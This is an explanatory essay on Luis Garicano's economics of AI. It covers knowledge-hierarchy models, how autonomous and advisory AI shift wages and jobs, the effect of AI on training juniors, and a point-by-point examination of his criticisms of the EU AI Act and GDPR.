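# Luis Garicano on AI, knowledge hierarchies and Europe's regulatory approach

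## Knowledge hierarchies and what AI changes in them

Luis Garicano is a Spanish economist who studies how firms use scarce knowledge and, in recent years, has also written about why Europe lags in technology. He is professor of public policy at the London School of Economics and earlier spent a decade at the University of Chicago's business school. In between, he served in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2022, according to the Hoover Institution, which interviewed him in December 2025. There he led the delegation of the Spanish party Ciudadanos and was economic coordinator of Renew Europe, the liberal group, according to his Project Syndicate author page. In 2024 he and Pieter Garicano, who works at the magazine Works in Progress, started the newsletter Silicon Continent, and they are its main authors. They started it to explain why the EU is falling behind Asia and the United States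 in AI, innovation and growth, and to look for remedies.

Most of what Garicano argues about AI and jobs goes back to a model in his 2000 paper *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*.

### How a hierarchy saves expert time

Knowledge takes effort to learn, and a person who has learned it has only so many hours in which to use it. If everybody could easily tell who knows the answer to a problem, firms would need little hierarchy. A household with a dead socket, for instance, knows to call an electrician. But often nobody can tell how hard a problem is before trying it, so firms save money by having lower-paid people try first. In the model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to experts who have learned to solve the rare ones. Any other division would send more questions to the experts and take up more of their time. Economists call such an organization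 a knowledge hierarchy. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers produce the documents, and partners step in when something unusual turns up.

The versions economists now use to study AI take each person's knowledge as given, which simplifies the arithmetic. A person with knowledge z solves a share z of the problems she meets, and each solved problem is worth 1. A request for help takes a fraction h of an expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. A worker needs help with the remaining share, 1 − z, so she uses h(1 − z) of an expert's time, and one expert can serve 1/(h(1 − z)) workers.

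Suppose workers can solve 60 percent of their problems (z = 0.6), an expert can solve 90 percent, and each request for help takes a quarter of the expert's time (h = 0.25). One expert can then serve 1/(0.25 × 0.4) = 10 workers. Out of ten problems, the workers solve six and send her four. One of the four is too hard even for her, so she solves three and the team solves nine. If they all worked separately, the ten workers would solve six problems and the expert would solve 0.9 of her own on average, for a total of 6.9. The hierarchy raises output by about 30 percent because the expert works only on problems the workers can't solve. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated a gain of 30 percent or more among American lawyers, but the numbers in this example are invented and the match is a coincidence.

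One expert can serve twice as many people if the workers improve to z = 0.8, or if each question takes half as much of the expert's time (h = 0.125). Either way, the team grows to twenty workers and solves 18 problems. Better-trained workers ask less and decide more for themselves, while faster help makes workers' own knowledge less valuable. Raising a worker from z = 0.6 to 0.8 frees 0.05 units of expert time when h is 0.25, but only 0.025 when h is 0.125. Since training costs money, a firm with faster communication will buy less of it and let its workers ask.

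Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, extended the analysis of knowledge hierarchies from a single firm to an economy with wages, and found that hierarchies widen the gaps in both knowledge and pay. An expert at the top of a hierarchy applies her knowledge to many people's problems, so knowing a little more is worth a lot.

### Cheap information against cheap communication

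Computers make it easier both to look things up and to ask the boss. The model implies that the first change should move decisions down the hierarchy and the second should move them up. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) illustrates this with two occupations. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country had to settle matters of war and peace himself, but now he can consult his government and rarely makes a major decision. Nurses, who now have better information, diagnose and treat complaints that used to require a doctor.

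To test this properly, they combined two sources of data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up their tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. A commercial database showed which software each firm used. The study treated enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins a company's records of orders, stocks, staff and money in one system, as a sign that managers could get information easily. It treated computer-aided design and manufacturing software as a sign that workers could do so, and intranets as a sign that people could communicate easily.

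Plant managers had more autonomy from headquarters if they had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, and less if their firm had an intranet. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers and more people under each manager. Intranets were also associated with less autonomy for workers, but that estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

The most persuasive result is that the technologies had opposite effects. If computers mainly made coordination easier, ERP and intranets should both have shifted decisions to the plants, and if they mainly automated routine work, design software should have reduced workers' discretion. The effects look small. A 60 percent rise in the use of ERP went with an increase of 0.038 standard deviations in plant managers' say. Bloom and colleagues still call this substantial, because it would take a 38 percent rise in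 the share of graduates to match it. To test whether ERP caused the increase, they used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had less say. The second link is only weakly significant, and the check covers only continental Europe.

### Machines with tacit knowledge

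Software of this kind helped people know things or ask others for help. It could not do work that depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn through experience and cannot fully write down. Programmers need explicit rules, which an experienced negotiator, for example, cannot supply. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from the observation that AI learns from examples, as people do, and so can pick up tacit knowledge. But while a person can use her knowledge only during the hours she works, a firm can run a trained AI on as much computing power as it can rent.

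Ide and Talamàs, both at IESE Business School, add AI to Garicano's hierarchy. In their model, one unit of compute creates one AI agent, equivalent to one person's time, and all agents have the same knowledge, z_AI. Autonomous AI can complete work without human involvement. It can work alone, under a human expert, or as the expert whom human workers consult. Non-autonomous AI needs a person in the process and can only give advice. Compute is plentiful relative to human time, so some AI agents always have no person to work with.

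If AI is autonomous, those spare agents work alone and each produce z_AI, which sets the rent of a unit of compute. A person with exactly AI's knowledge is a perfect substitute for it, so she earns z_AI too. She always loses, because before AI her place in a hierarchy paid her more than she could produce alone. The most knowledgeable people gain, as long as AI cannot solve everything, because they can run large teams of cheap AI workers. The least knowledgeable lose if AI is weak, because it competes with them for routine work and the best experts switch from supervising them to supervising machines. Once AI is good enough, they gain too, because it gives them cheap help.

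Non-autonomous AI turns this around. Spare compute has nothing to do, so its price falls to zero. People at the bottom get free advice and face no machine competing for their own work, while experts acquire a free rival in giving advice and still cannot hand routine work to machines. In one case that Ide and Talamàs plot, human knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1, h is one half and AI solves 85 percent of problems. Their equations then imply these wages, in units of one solved problem:

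| A person who alone can solve | Without AI | Autonomous AI | Non-autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| no problems | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 85 percent of problems | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| all problems | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because all available compute is used. A law that kept AI in an advisory role would increase equality but reduce output.

The distinction may also explain two findings by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that seem to conflict. Among 5,179 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised novices' productivity by 34 percent, yet American payroll data show young workers losing jobs in the fields most exposed to AI. In *AI and the Future of Talent*, a talk in Hong Kong, Garicano (2025) argued that the support agents had an adviser, while the payroll figures come from firms that use AI as a substitute. He noted that the losses in the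 payroll study cluster where AI automates tasks, not where it assists. This gives his explanation some support, although he fitted it to results he already knew.

All of this assumes that knowledge is a single ladder, on which anyone higher up can do everything that anyone lower down can. Actual AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, and Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, drop that assumption. In their newer model, AI tries every problem first and refers its failures to people, who must spend time on a problem to find out whether they can solve it. Suppose people solve four out of every ten referrals. AI then improves and takes over one of those four, along with four of the six that people would have failed at. People now solve three out of five, so an hour of their work is more valuable, even though AI needs them for fewer problems. The gain disappears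 if people and AI can fully combine their partial solutions, because then none of the problems that AI newly masters is one that people would have failed at.

### When compute outgrows the supply of work

The main model of Ide and Talamàs assumes there are more worthwhile problems than people and machines together could ever attempt. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025), a short chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, builds on their extension of the model to examine what happens when this assumption fails. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) explains that compute can be abundant relative to human time and still scarce relative to opportunities, meaning the work there is to do. Who works and who gets paid depends on how abundant compute is relative to opportunities.

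While compute is scarce in this sense, everyone has work. Opportunities are free because there are more of them than anyone can use, and the owners of compute rent it out for z_AI. A worker who solves a problem herself saves the firm compute or expert time, and her wage reflects that saving. Garicano likens compute to fuel and wages to a payment for fuel efficiency. Experts are paid for what they can solve beyond AI's level.

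If compute exceeds the supply of opportunities and AI is autonomous, some compute sits idle and its price drops to zero. Nobody will then pay a worker to save compute, so everyone who knows less than AI loses their job. People who know more stay on to deal with AI's failures, but there are fewer of them each time AI improves. Because AI can work on an opportunity at no cost, each opportunity is worth z_AI to its holder, and the income goes to these holders. The chapter does not describe them, but a firm with captive customers or a licence that others cannot get would be a natural candidate. Garicano's slides label the limiting case, in which AI surpasses nearly all humans, "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

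The outcome is much gentler if compute is just as abundant but every piece of work still needs a person for judgment, accountability or a physical act. Human time is then the bottleneck. Everyone works and all income goes to wages, which become more equal because deep knowledge adds less when free AI already supplies so much of it. Garicano's example is radiology, where machines read some scans very well and a person stays in charge. The chapter omits the condition that opportunities must still outnumber people. If there were too little work for everyone, some people would be idle even if AI could do nothing alone, and the holders of opportunities could charge for them.

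The bad case depends on a fixed supply of opportunities, whereas Garicano's main result applies when entrepreneurs can create more at a cost of C each. He thinks of C as a packaging cost, which covers turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt. Somebody has to specify the job, find the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for.

An opportunity that AI works on alone yields z_AI on average. Competition drives profits to zero, so p + r = z_AI, where p is the price of the opportunity and r is the price of compute. If p were above C, entrepreneurs would create more opportunities until it fell. The price also cannot exceed z_AI, because nobody will pay more for an opportunity than it brings in. So p is the smaller of C and z_AI, and r is z_AI minus p.

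If AI solves 70 percent of problems and the cost C of creating a new opportunity is 0.2, the price p of an opportunity is also 0.2 and the price of compute is 0.5. Entrepreneurs create work until it absorbs all the compute, and people keep their jobs because their time saves compute that is still valuable. If C is 0.8, nobody creates new opportunities. Existing ones sell for 0.7, compute is free, and people who can solve less than 70 percent of problems are out of work. Garicano's policy conclusion is that access to data, liability rules, ways of verifying results and payment systems all affect C, and that lowering it moves the economy away from collapse.

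That is a real result, but a positive wage can still be very low. If a worker has AI as her helper and her firm makes zero profit, her wage is r(1 − h(1 − z)), which is proportional to the price of compute, r. That price was 0.7 when opportunities were free. At C = 0.2 it is 0.5, so her pay is 29 percent lower. At C = 0.69 the proposition still holds, but she earns almost nothing. She can also be worse off than before AI existed. Someone who solves 60 percent of problems on her own would have earned at least 0.6 in the old hierarchy, where opportunities were free. With h = 0.25 and C = 0.2, she now earns 0.45. Experts who supervise AI are unaffected, because they pay p + r for each AI worker, which equals z_AI whatever C is. The losses from costly opportunities fall on the owners of compute and the people who know less than AI.

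A constant C is also hard to believe. Entrepreneurs will probably package the easy needs first, so each new opportunity should cost more than the last. If compute grows fast enough, that cost will reach z_AI and the price of compute will fall to zero after all. AI might instead lower the cost by doing more of the packaging itself. Garicano's proof at one point writes the cost as C(z_AI), as if it depended on AI's ability, but the proposition holds it fixed, so the model can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

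The result also assumes that entrepreneurs can add opportunities without limit, each worth as much as the one before. Markets do not usually work like that. People want only so much customer support, for example, and its price falls as more is offered. Garicano replies that there are vast unmet needs, such as personalized education, continuous medical care, large infrastructure and scientific discovery. He is probably right that we will not run out of needs, but people may not be willing to pay more for meeting them than the packaging costs. The result also requires that anyone may enter the market, which is especially doubtful for schools and hospitals because governments decide who may offer what.

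## Which jobs and career paths survive

Garicano's hierarchy models treat work as a stream of separate problems, but most jobs combine tasks that depend on each other. In *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach* (June 2026), he and two economists at the University of Hong Kong, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argue that this interdependence will protect many people from AI. Economists often measure an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. But employers pay for jobs, not tasks, so high exposure does not by itself predict job loss. Job loss also depends on how much it costs to separate the exposed tasks from the others.

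The book borrows from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because arranging everything through markets is costly. The journalist Peter Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, describes how Garicano applies this to jobs. A historian who studied only May 13, 1775, for example, would know that day better than anyone, but she would spend so much time consulting the experts on May 12 and May 14 that the extra depth would not be worth it.

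### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. If the tasks are cheap to separate (a weak bundle), AI does one alone and the worker's job narrows to the other. If separating them costs too much (a strong bundle), AI helps the worker with one task, which makes her better at her job, but she still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

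Narrowing a job does not necessarily reduce employment. Suppose a service takes an hour of work and AI can do half of it for free. Employment then stays the same only if customers buy twice as much. If wages don't change and competition makes firms pass on the saving, the price halves. With a price elasticity of demand of 1, customers buy exactly twice as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 41 percent more, and employment falls by 29 percent. Automation in weak bundles therefore reduces employment when demand is sufficiently inelastic. The same arithmetic applies to a strong bundle if AI lets a worker finish the whole job in half the time, so bundling keeps a person in the job but does not guarantee that firms will need as many people.

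In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains why some tasks are costly to separate. Customers are unpredictable, so a routine call about a bug can turn into a delicate dispute, and switching between AI and a person midway is expensive. Wu saw this at a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialized AI model for two years and still needed people to notice what callers left unsaid. Doing one task can also make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better because she has spoken to the patient. And if AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, which is a problem because banks and regulators want someone to hold responsible.

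Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could easily book flights without them, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who remain sell more expensive and complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation replaced the weak part of the job and left the strong part. But average earnings would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had lost their jobs and nobody had received a raise.

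Accounting is a better example for Garicano's argument. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 percent probability of automation for accountants and auditors. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official forecasts project 5 percent growth through 2034, compared with a 6 percent fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Clerks record transactions, while accountants apply tax law to a client's situation and carry the legal risk of signing an audit.

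AI can itself lower the cost of separating tasks. In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), firms combine tasks partly because a skilled worker's time is expensive and each hand-off wastes some of it. If AI takes over several steps and the worker only needs enough skill to check the result, her time costs less and the firm has less reason to avoid hand-offs. Garicano accepts that AI can break up jobs. In a July 2026 talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he described unbundling, not automation, as the real threat to workers, because AI may take tasks out of a job until little is left, and many more people can do what remains for less money.

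### Three tiers and the limits of authority

The autonomy threshold is the level of ability at which AI can do a given job alone. Cruise control helps a driver, but a self-driving car competes with her. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano predicts that people with simple tasks will become increasingly productive until AI crosses the threshold and their work is worth nothing. The threshold is higher for messy jobs. Governments can also raise it. Notaries in continental Europe, for example, survive because the law requires them.

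Tier 1 of the book's classification covers clean tasks with easily checked results, such as writing a well-specified function or drafting a routine contract clause. AI is already crossing the threshold here, and Garicano expects this tier to stay at a few percent of jobs. He places most careers in tier 2, which contains strong bundles such as the jobs of nurses and factory managers. Tier 3 covers entrepreneurs, senior managers and others whose value rests on authority and relationships, and he gives it a double-digit share of work. He acknowledges that little good research exists on which bundles will survive, so these shares are best read as guesses. Messiness alone does not protect a job. Coy reports Garicano's warning that a kiosk may still replace a receptionist, even though every visitor wants something different, because the thinking involved is easy.

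Authority matters because no contract covers everything. If an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, somebody has to decide who waits. Garicano argues that AI cannot do this well because people tell sensitive things only to those they trust, and often withhold what they know to keep their bargaining power. Someone must also answer for the decision. A firm can fire a manager and a court can hold her liable, but neither can do much to an AI agent. Finally, people who cannot judge a decision by its outcome look at how it was reached, and they accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair.

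Most of this concerns institutions, which can change. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire such standing, but the company registries, licensing bodies and courts that support human managers took centuries to build. That is a good reason to expect delay, but the delay need not preserve many jobs, since one manager might sign off on the work of a thousand AI agents.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A year later researchers did release a model, CheXNet, that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that demand for human radiologists is at an all-time high. In July 2026 Garicano said on *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, a podcast from the investment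 firm William Blair, that American radiologists' pay and the number in training had both reached records.

In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano told the political theorist Yascha Mounk that radiologists spend only about 30 percent of their time looking at scans. In his New Year's letter he gives 36 percent, a figure from a small 2013 study. Radiologists spend the rest of their time on patients, colleagues and trainees. That other work explains why AI cannot do the whole job, but not why hospitals are hiring. If AI read every scan and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.4 times as many patients, and hospitals would need 30 percent fewer radiologists.

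So either demand has grown a lot or AI is saving much less time than it could. Garicano stresses demand, and imagines people might have a full-body scan every month if scans were cheap. But radiologists may also still be checking the scans themselves, because they have to sign the diagnosis. In that case, the boom is weak evidence about what will happen if hospitals let AI read scans alone.

### How many people, and which ones

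Garicano told Mounk that if AI does 99 tasks and a person must do the hundredth, the person is the scarce resource and captures the income. Mounk replied that this depends on how many people the task needs and how many can do it. If it takes seven brilliant people, only those seven benefit and they get rich, but if it takes a thousand and a million can do it, even the thousand earn little. Garicano answered that examples like driving are unusually well defined and repetitive. That is a reason to expect people to stay in most jobs, but it doesn't show how many will stay or what they will earn. He addressed this more directly in the William Blair interview, where he said that the professions that do best will combine a strong bundle with elastic demand and barriers to entry. A nurse who relies on AI for diagnoses is more useful, but her pay may still fall if anyone can now become a nurse.

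Strong bundles may also protect senior people at the expense of juniors. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models jobs in which the most expert task sets the wage. Giving an expert routine work wastes expensive time, but anyone else who does it must first learn what the expert already knows. A law firm might still have an associate review the documents. If AI can do the review, and using it well requires the partner's knowledge of the case, the partner may run it herself, in which case she keeps her job and the associate's disappears.

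The rapid improvement of AI is harder to answer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

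These are complete projects, so we can no longer say that AI automates only tasks. However, freelance projects are also the easiest work to separate from a firm. The client has already written a brief and gathered the files, and the freelancer hands over a finished product. Garicano's theory predicts that AI will replace workers in such weak bundles. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), which did find that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the more exposed categories. The index does not test whether AI could work out what a client really needs, win over a reluctant colleague or take the blame for a failure.

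How fast AI improves still matters for messy jobs. Hand-offs between AI and a person are a drawback only while AI cannot handle the delicate part of the call. Talking to the patient helps a radiologist read the scan, but a transcript of the conversation might help an AI in the same way. If AI can do every task in a bundle, the bundle does not need to be split. Someone would still have to be held responsible, even with more capable AI, but that may take only a few people.

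### Who trains the next experts

Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Professional firms get around this by training juniors in exchange for routine work. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers her salary and the cost of teaching her. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano argues that AI undermines this exchange by doing the same work almost for free. He also describes a supervision threshold, the skill needed to notice and correct an AI's mistakes. People above the threshold can use AI to multiply their output instead of competing with it, as those below must. The threshold rises as AI improves, while juniors lose the routine work that used to help them reach it.

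Garicano and Luis Rayo, now at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, had worked out the economics of such bargains long before, in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). They consider an expert who can pass on knowledge as fast as she likes to a novice who has no money and can leave at any time. If she teaches him everything at once, he leaves without paying. So she teaches him gradually, and he hands over everything he produces until the training ends.

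Suppose a fully trained worker produces 1 a year, the interest rate is r, and training lasts T years. If the novice leaves at time t, when he can produce y a year, his future income is worth y/r. If he stays, he earns nothing for another T − t years and 1 a year after that, which is worth e^(−r(T − t))/r. The expert teaches him just enough to make him indifferent between leaving and staying, so y = e^(−r(T − t)). His output therefore grows at the interest rate, from e^(−rT) at the start of training to 1 at the end.

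Growth and discounting cancel out, so each year of his output is worth e^(−rT) at the start of training. The expert collects this for T years and earns T × e^(−rT) in total. Longer training gives her more years of his output but makes each year worth less, because she has to start him with less knowledge. Her best choice is T = 1/r, so he starts at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of full output. At an interest rate of 10 percent, training lasts ten years.

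In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI that takes over the simplest work. The outcome depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), AI's level is below the 37 percent of a fully trained worker's output at which training would have started anyway. Training still lasts 1/r years, where r is the interest rate, and is at least as profitable as before AI. If the ratio is lower, a novice at 37 percent has nothing to offer, so the expert has to start the novice at a higher level and has less knowledge left to sell. The 2013 paper shows that the output of a novice who starts above 37 percent still grows at rate r, which implies that training shortens to ln(ratio)/r years. With a ratio of 2 and an interest rate of 10 percent, training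 lasts 6.9 years.

The expert's profit falls only a little when the ratio first drops below e. By the same formula, she earns 3.7 years' worth of full output when the ratio is above e and 3.5 when it is 2. At a ratio of 1.2 she earns only 1.5, which may not cover the cost of hiring and teaching someone. AI also makes fully trained workers more productive, and at a ratio of 2 a productivity gain of about 6 percent would restore her old profit. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the floor and the ceiling.

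In the model, training is slow only because the expert gains from delay, so a shorter apprenticeship benefits the novice. Real lawyers and surgeons also need years of practice. If nobody can shorten those years, a fall in the value of junior work will do more damage than the formula implies.

No one appears to have measured the ratio in any profession. When the research group Epoch AI asked Garicano about it on a podcast in the autumn of 2025, he said that he and Rayo were inviting others to try. He agreed that any estimate might be out of date within three years.

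### Evidence on junior hiring

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggests that an AI assistant can help train workers as well as make them more productive. Garicano told Epoch AI that agents seemed to retain some of what they had learned even when the assistant was off. But the study followed people who already had jobs, so it cannot show whether the firm will keep hiring novices.

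Two other studies from 2025 are more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the largest American payroll provider through July 2025 and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini used data on some 62 million workers to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. Neither study is an experiment, and exposed firms may have had other reasons to cut back, such as having hired too many people in 2021. Garicano called the evidence mixed and pointed to a study of Brazil by de Souza. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) concluded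 that generative AI is likely to shift what firms spend on training, which could affect early careers.

Garicano's emphasis has shifted. In 2025 he stressed the fall in junior hiring, citing a 25 percent drop in the hiring of new graduates that the investment firm SignalFire found in LinkedIn profiles, although he called this the weakest type of correlation. In early 2026 he told Mounk that AI was so far assisting workers more than replacing them. He said the numbers of translators, customer-service agents and programmers had not fallen much, and McKinsey's new class was bigger than the last. By July he again said that firms probably could not hire as many juniors. These statements are compatible, since a sharp fall in the hiring of 22-year-olds barely changes an occupation's total employment.

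### Other ways to pay for training

If juniors' routine work cannot cover the cost of their training, somebody else has to fund it or they have to learn faster. In Silicon Continent, Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. He also suggests that competitors share the cost through industry consortia. Firms could hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review AI's output. Rayo mentions contracts under which trainees would work for lower pay for some years after their training. But a trained worker can leave unless a court enforces the contract, and this same problem made apprenticeships slow.

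Rayo considers better education a more reasonable route, and Garicano also wants universities to take over part of the apprenticeship. He told William Blair that firms will not hire a graduate who can do 60 percent of a job if AI already does 80 percent. Universities would have to keep raising graduates' starting level as AI improves, and much of what juniors learn at work is tacit knowledge, which is hard to teach in a classroom. According to Coy, Garicano expects new graduates to end up paying for their internships if universities cannot provide this training.

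## His case against the EU AI Act, and the replies

If universities have to take students further before their first job, AI tutors could help. Garicano considers education one of the most promising uses of AI, and he uses an AI tutor as his main example when criticizing the EU's AI Act.

The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems. Firms must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and most other uses face few rules or none. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It can be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or it can be intended for a sensitive area such as education or hiring.

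General-purpose AI models have separate rules because they have no single use to classify. Their makers must publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its maker must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

### The AI tutor and the legal text

In *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, published in Silicon Continent in autumn 2025, Luis Garicano describes an American entrepreneur whose software identifies what each child struggles with and adapts the lessons. The entrepreneur told Garicano he would stay out of Europe because such a product would soon be illegal there. Garicano then lists the duties that high-risk status would bring. Pieter Garicano had published a longer list in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* in October 2024.

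The tutor would not be illegal. Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet the Act's requirements, and the tutor may not be high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, including when the results steer a student's learning, which seems to describe an adaptive tutor. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* are narrower. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades. A language app that students use by choice is not, and neither is a tool that adapts lessons for students with dyslexia but plays no part in grading.

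This helps less than it seems to. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems only in May 2026, months after Garicano wrote. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Schools will also want a tutor that tells teachers how their pupils are doing, and that version is the most likely to count as high-risk.

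A company that provides an AI tutor classed as high-risk has to set up a risk management system, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and register in an EU database. The tutor must log events automatically, and a person must be able to oversee it. The Garicanos list all of these duties, but several are lighter than they suggest.

Luis Garicano told Epoch AI that training data must be free of errors, which is impossible for a model trained on the internet, though he had said a moment earlier that this applied only "to the extent possible". The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" in view of the system's purpose. The data don't have to be free of all bias, but companies must look for biases that could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take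 appropriate measures against them.

Pieter Garicano writes that a designated authority must verify the compliance of the start-up's AI tutor and issue a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makers of high-risk education systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. He also lists a fundamental rights impact assessment among the start-up's duties, but Article 27 assigns it to public bodies and other providers of public services, in this case the school. The maximum fine he quotes, €15 million or 3 percent of revenue, whichever is higher, applies to large companies. For a start-up, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with €1 million in revenue risks a fine of up to €30,000.

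Article 14 requires human oversight through a design that lets people monitor the system and step in, to a degree that fits the risk, but a teacher does not have to approve every exercise. Pieter Garicano's most striking example, an AI bank teller that needs two people to check it, is based on a rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies a person by comparing her with a database. The rule does not cover a bank that only confirms a customer is who she claims to be.

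The Act does ban one of the tutor's features. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the tutor may not watch a child's face for signs of frustration. The Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a tutor may still offer an easier exercise to a child who has failed the same question four times.

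GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Garicano is right that this makes it hard to record everything a child does in case it proves useful. He also argues that a fully automated tutor would need human review at each step, because people have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. But that right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which might include moving a child to a lower track but almost certainly not choosing her next fractions exercise.

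The remaining requirements are still a lot of work for a small firm. Pieter Garicano compares such rules to making everyone who bakes cookies buy a $1 million machine, which Google can afford but a local bakery cannot. If compliance cost €300,000, to take an invented figure, a company with 1,000 pupils would pay €300 per pupil, while one with a million would pay 30 cents. Start-ups also cannot easily afford lawyers to tell them that a rule is milder than it looks, so even if the American entrepreneur misread the law, European children still do not get his tutor.

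### How the law came about

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when Garicano was a Member of the European Parliament. He had returned to academia by the time Parliament settled its position in 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, one week before the Council, which represents national governments, was due to finish its own draft.

Garicano's account of what happened next relies on a September 2025 interview in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission. Mazzini recalled enormous time pressure and apocalyptic scenarios. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Later that year Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI might lead to human extinction. With their mandates ending in spring 2024, lawmakers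 added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate one. Mazzini now wants to stop the Act or change it substantially. He doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all, and thinks closing specific legal gaps would have been better.

The panic cannot have caused the rules for the tutor, because the high-risk categories were already in the 2021 draft. Garicano acknowledges this in his post, although on the Epoch AI podcast he blamed the panic for guardrails "all over the place".

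He blames the rest on incentives in Brussels. The EU's budget is about 1 percent of its national income, and it has little power to tax, so officials who want to achieve something have to legislate. Garicano imagines a director-general for housing, a field in which the Commission has little money or power. If she wants promotion to a more important department, her best route is a new law. Members of Parliament will gladly work on it, and national governments can appear to act without fighting interest groups at home. To repeal the law later, the people who negotiated every detail of it would have to admit a mistake.

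That plausibly explains why the EU passes so many laws and repeals so few. But it would apply equally to a good law, so it is not evidence that the AI Act is a bad one.

### What GDPR did to start-ups

Garicano expects the AI Act to add to the damage GDPR has done. He told Epoch AI that all 15 papers on GDPR had found harm, such as less venture capital, fewer start-ups and higher compliance costs.

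The best-known studies mostly support him. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. But the study covered only the first few months after the change, and if investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison overstates Europe's loss.

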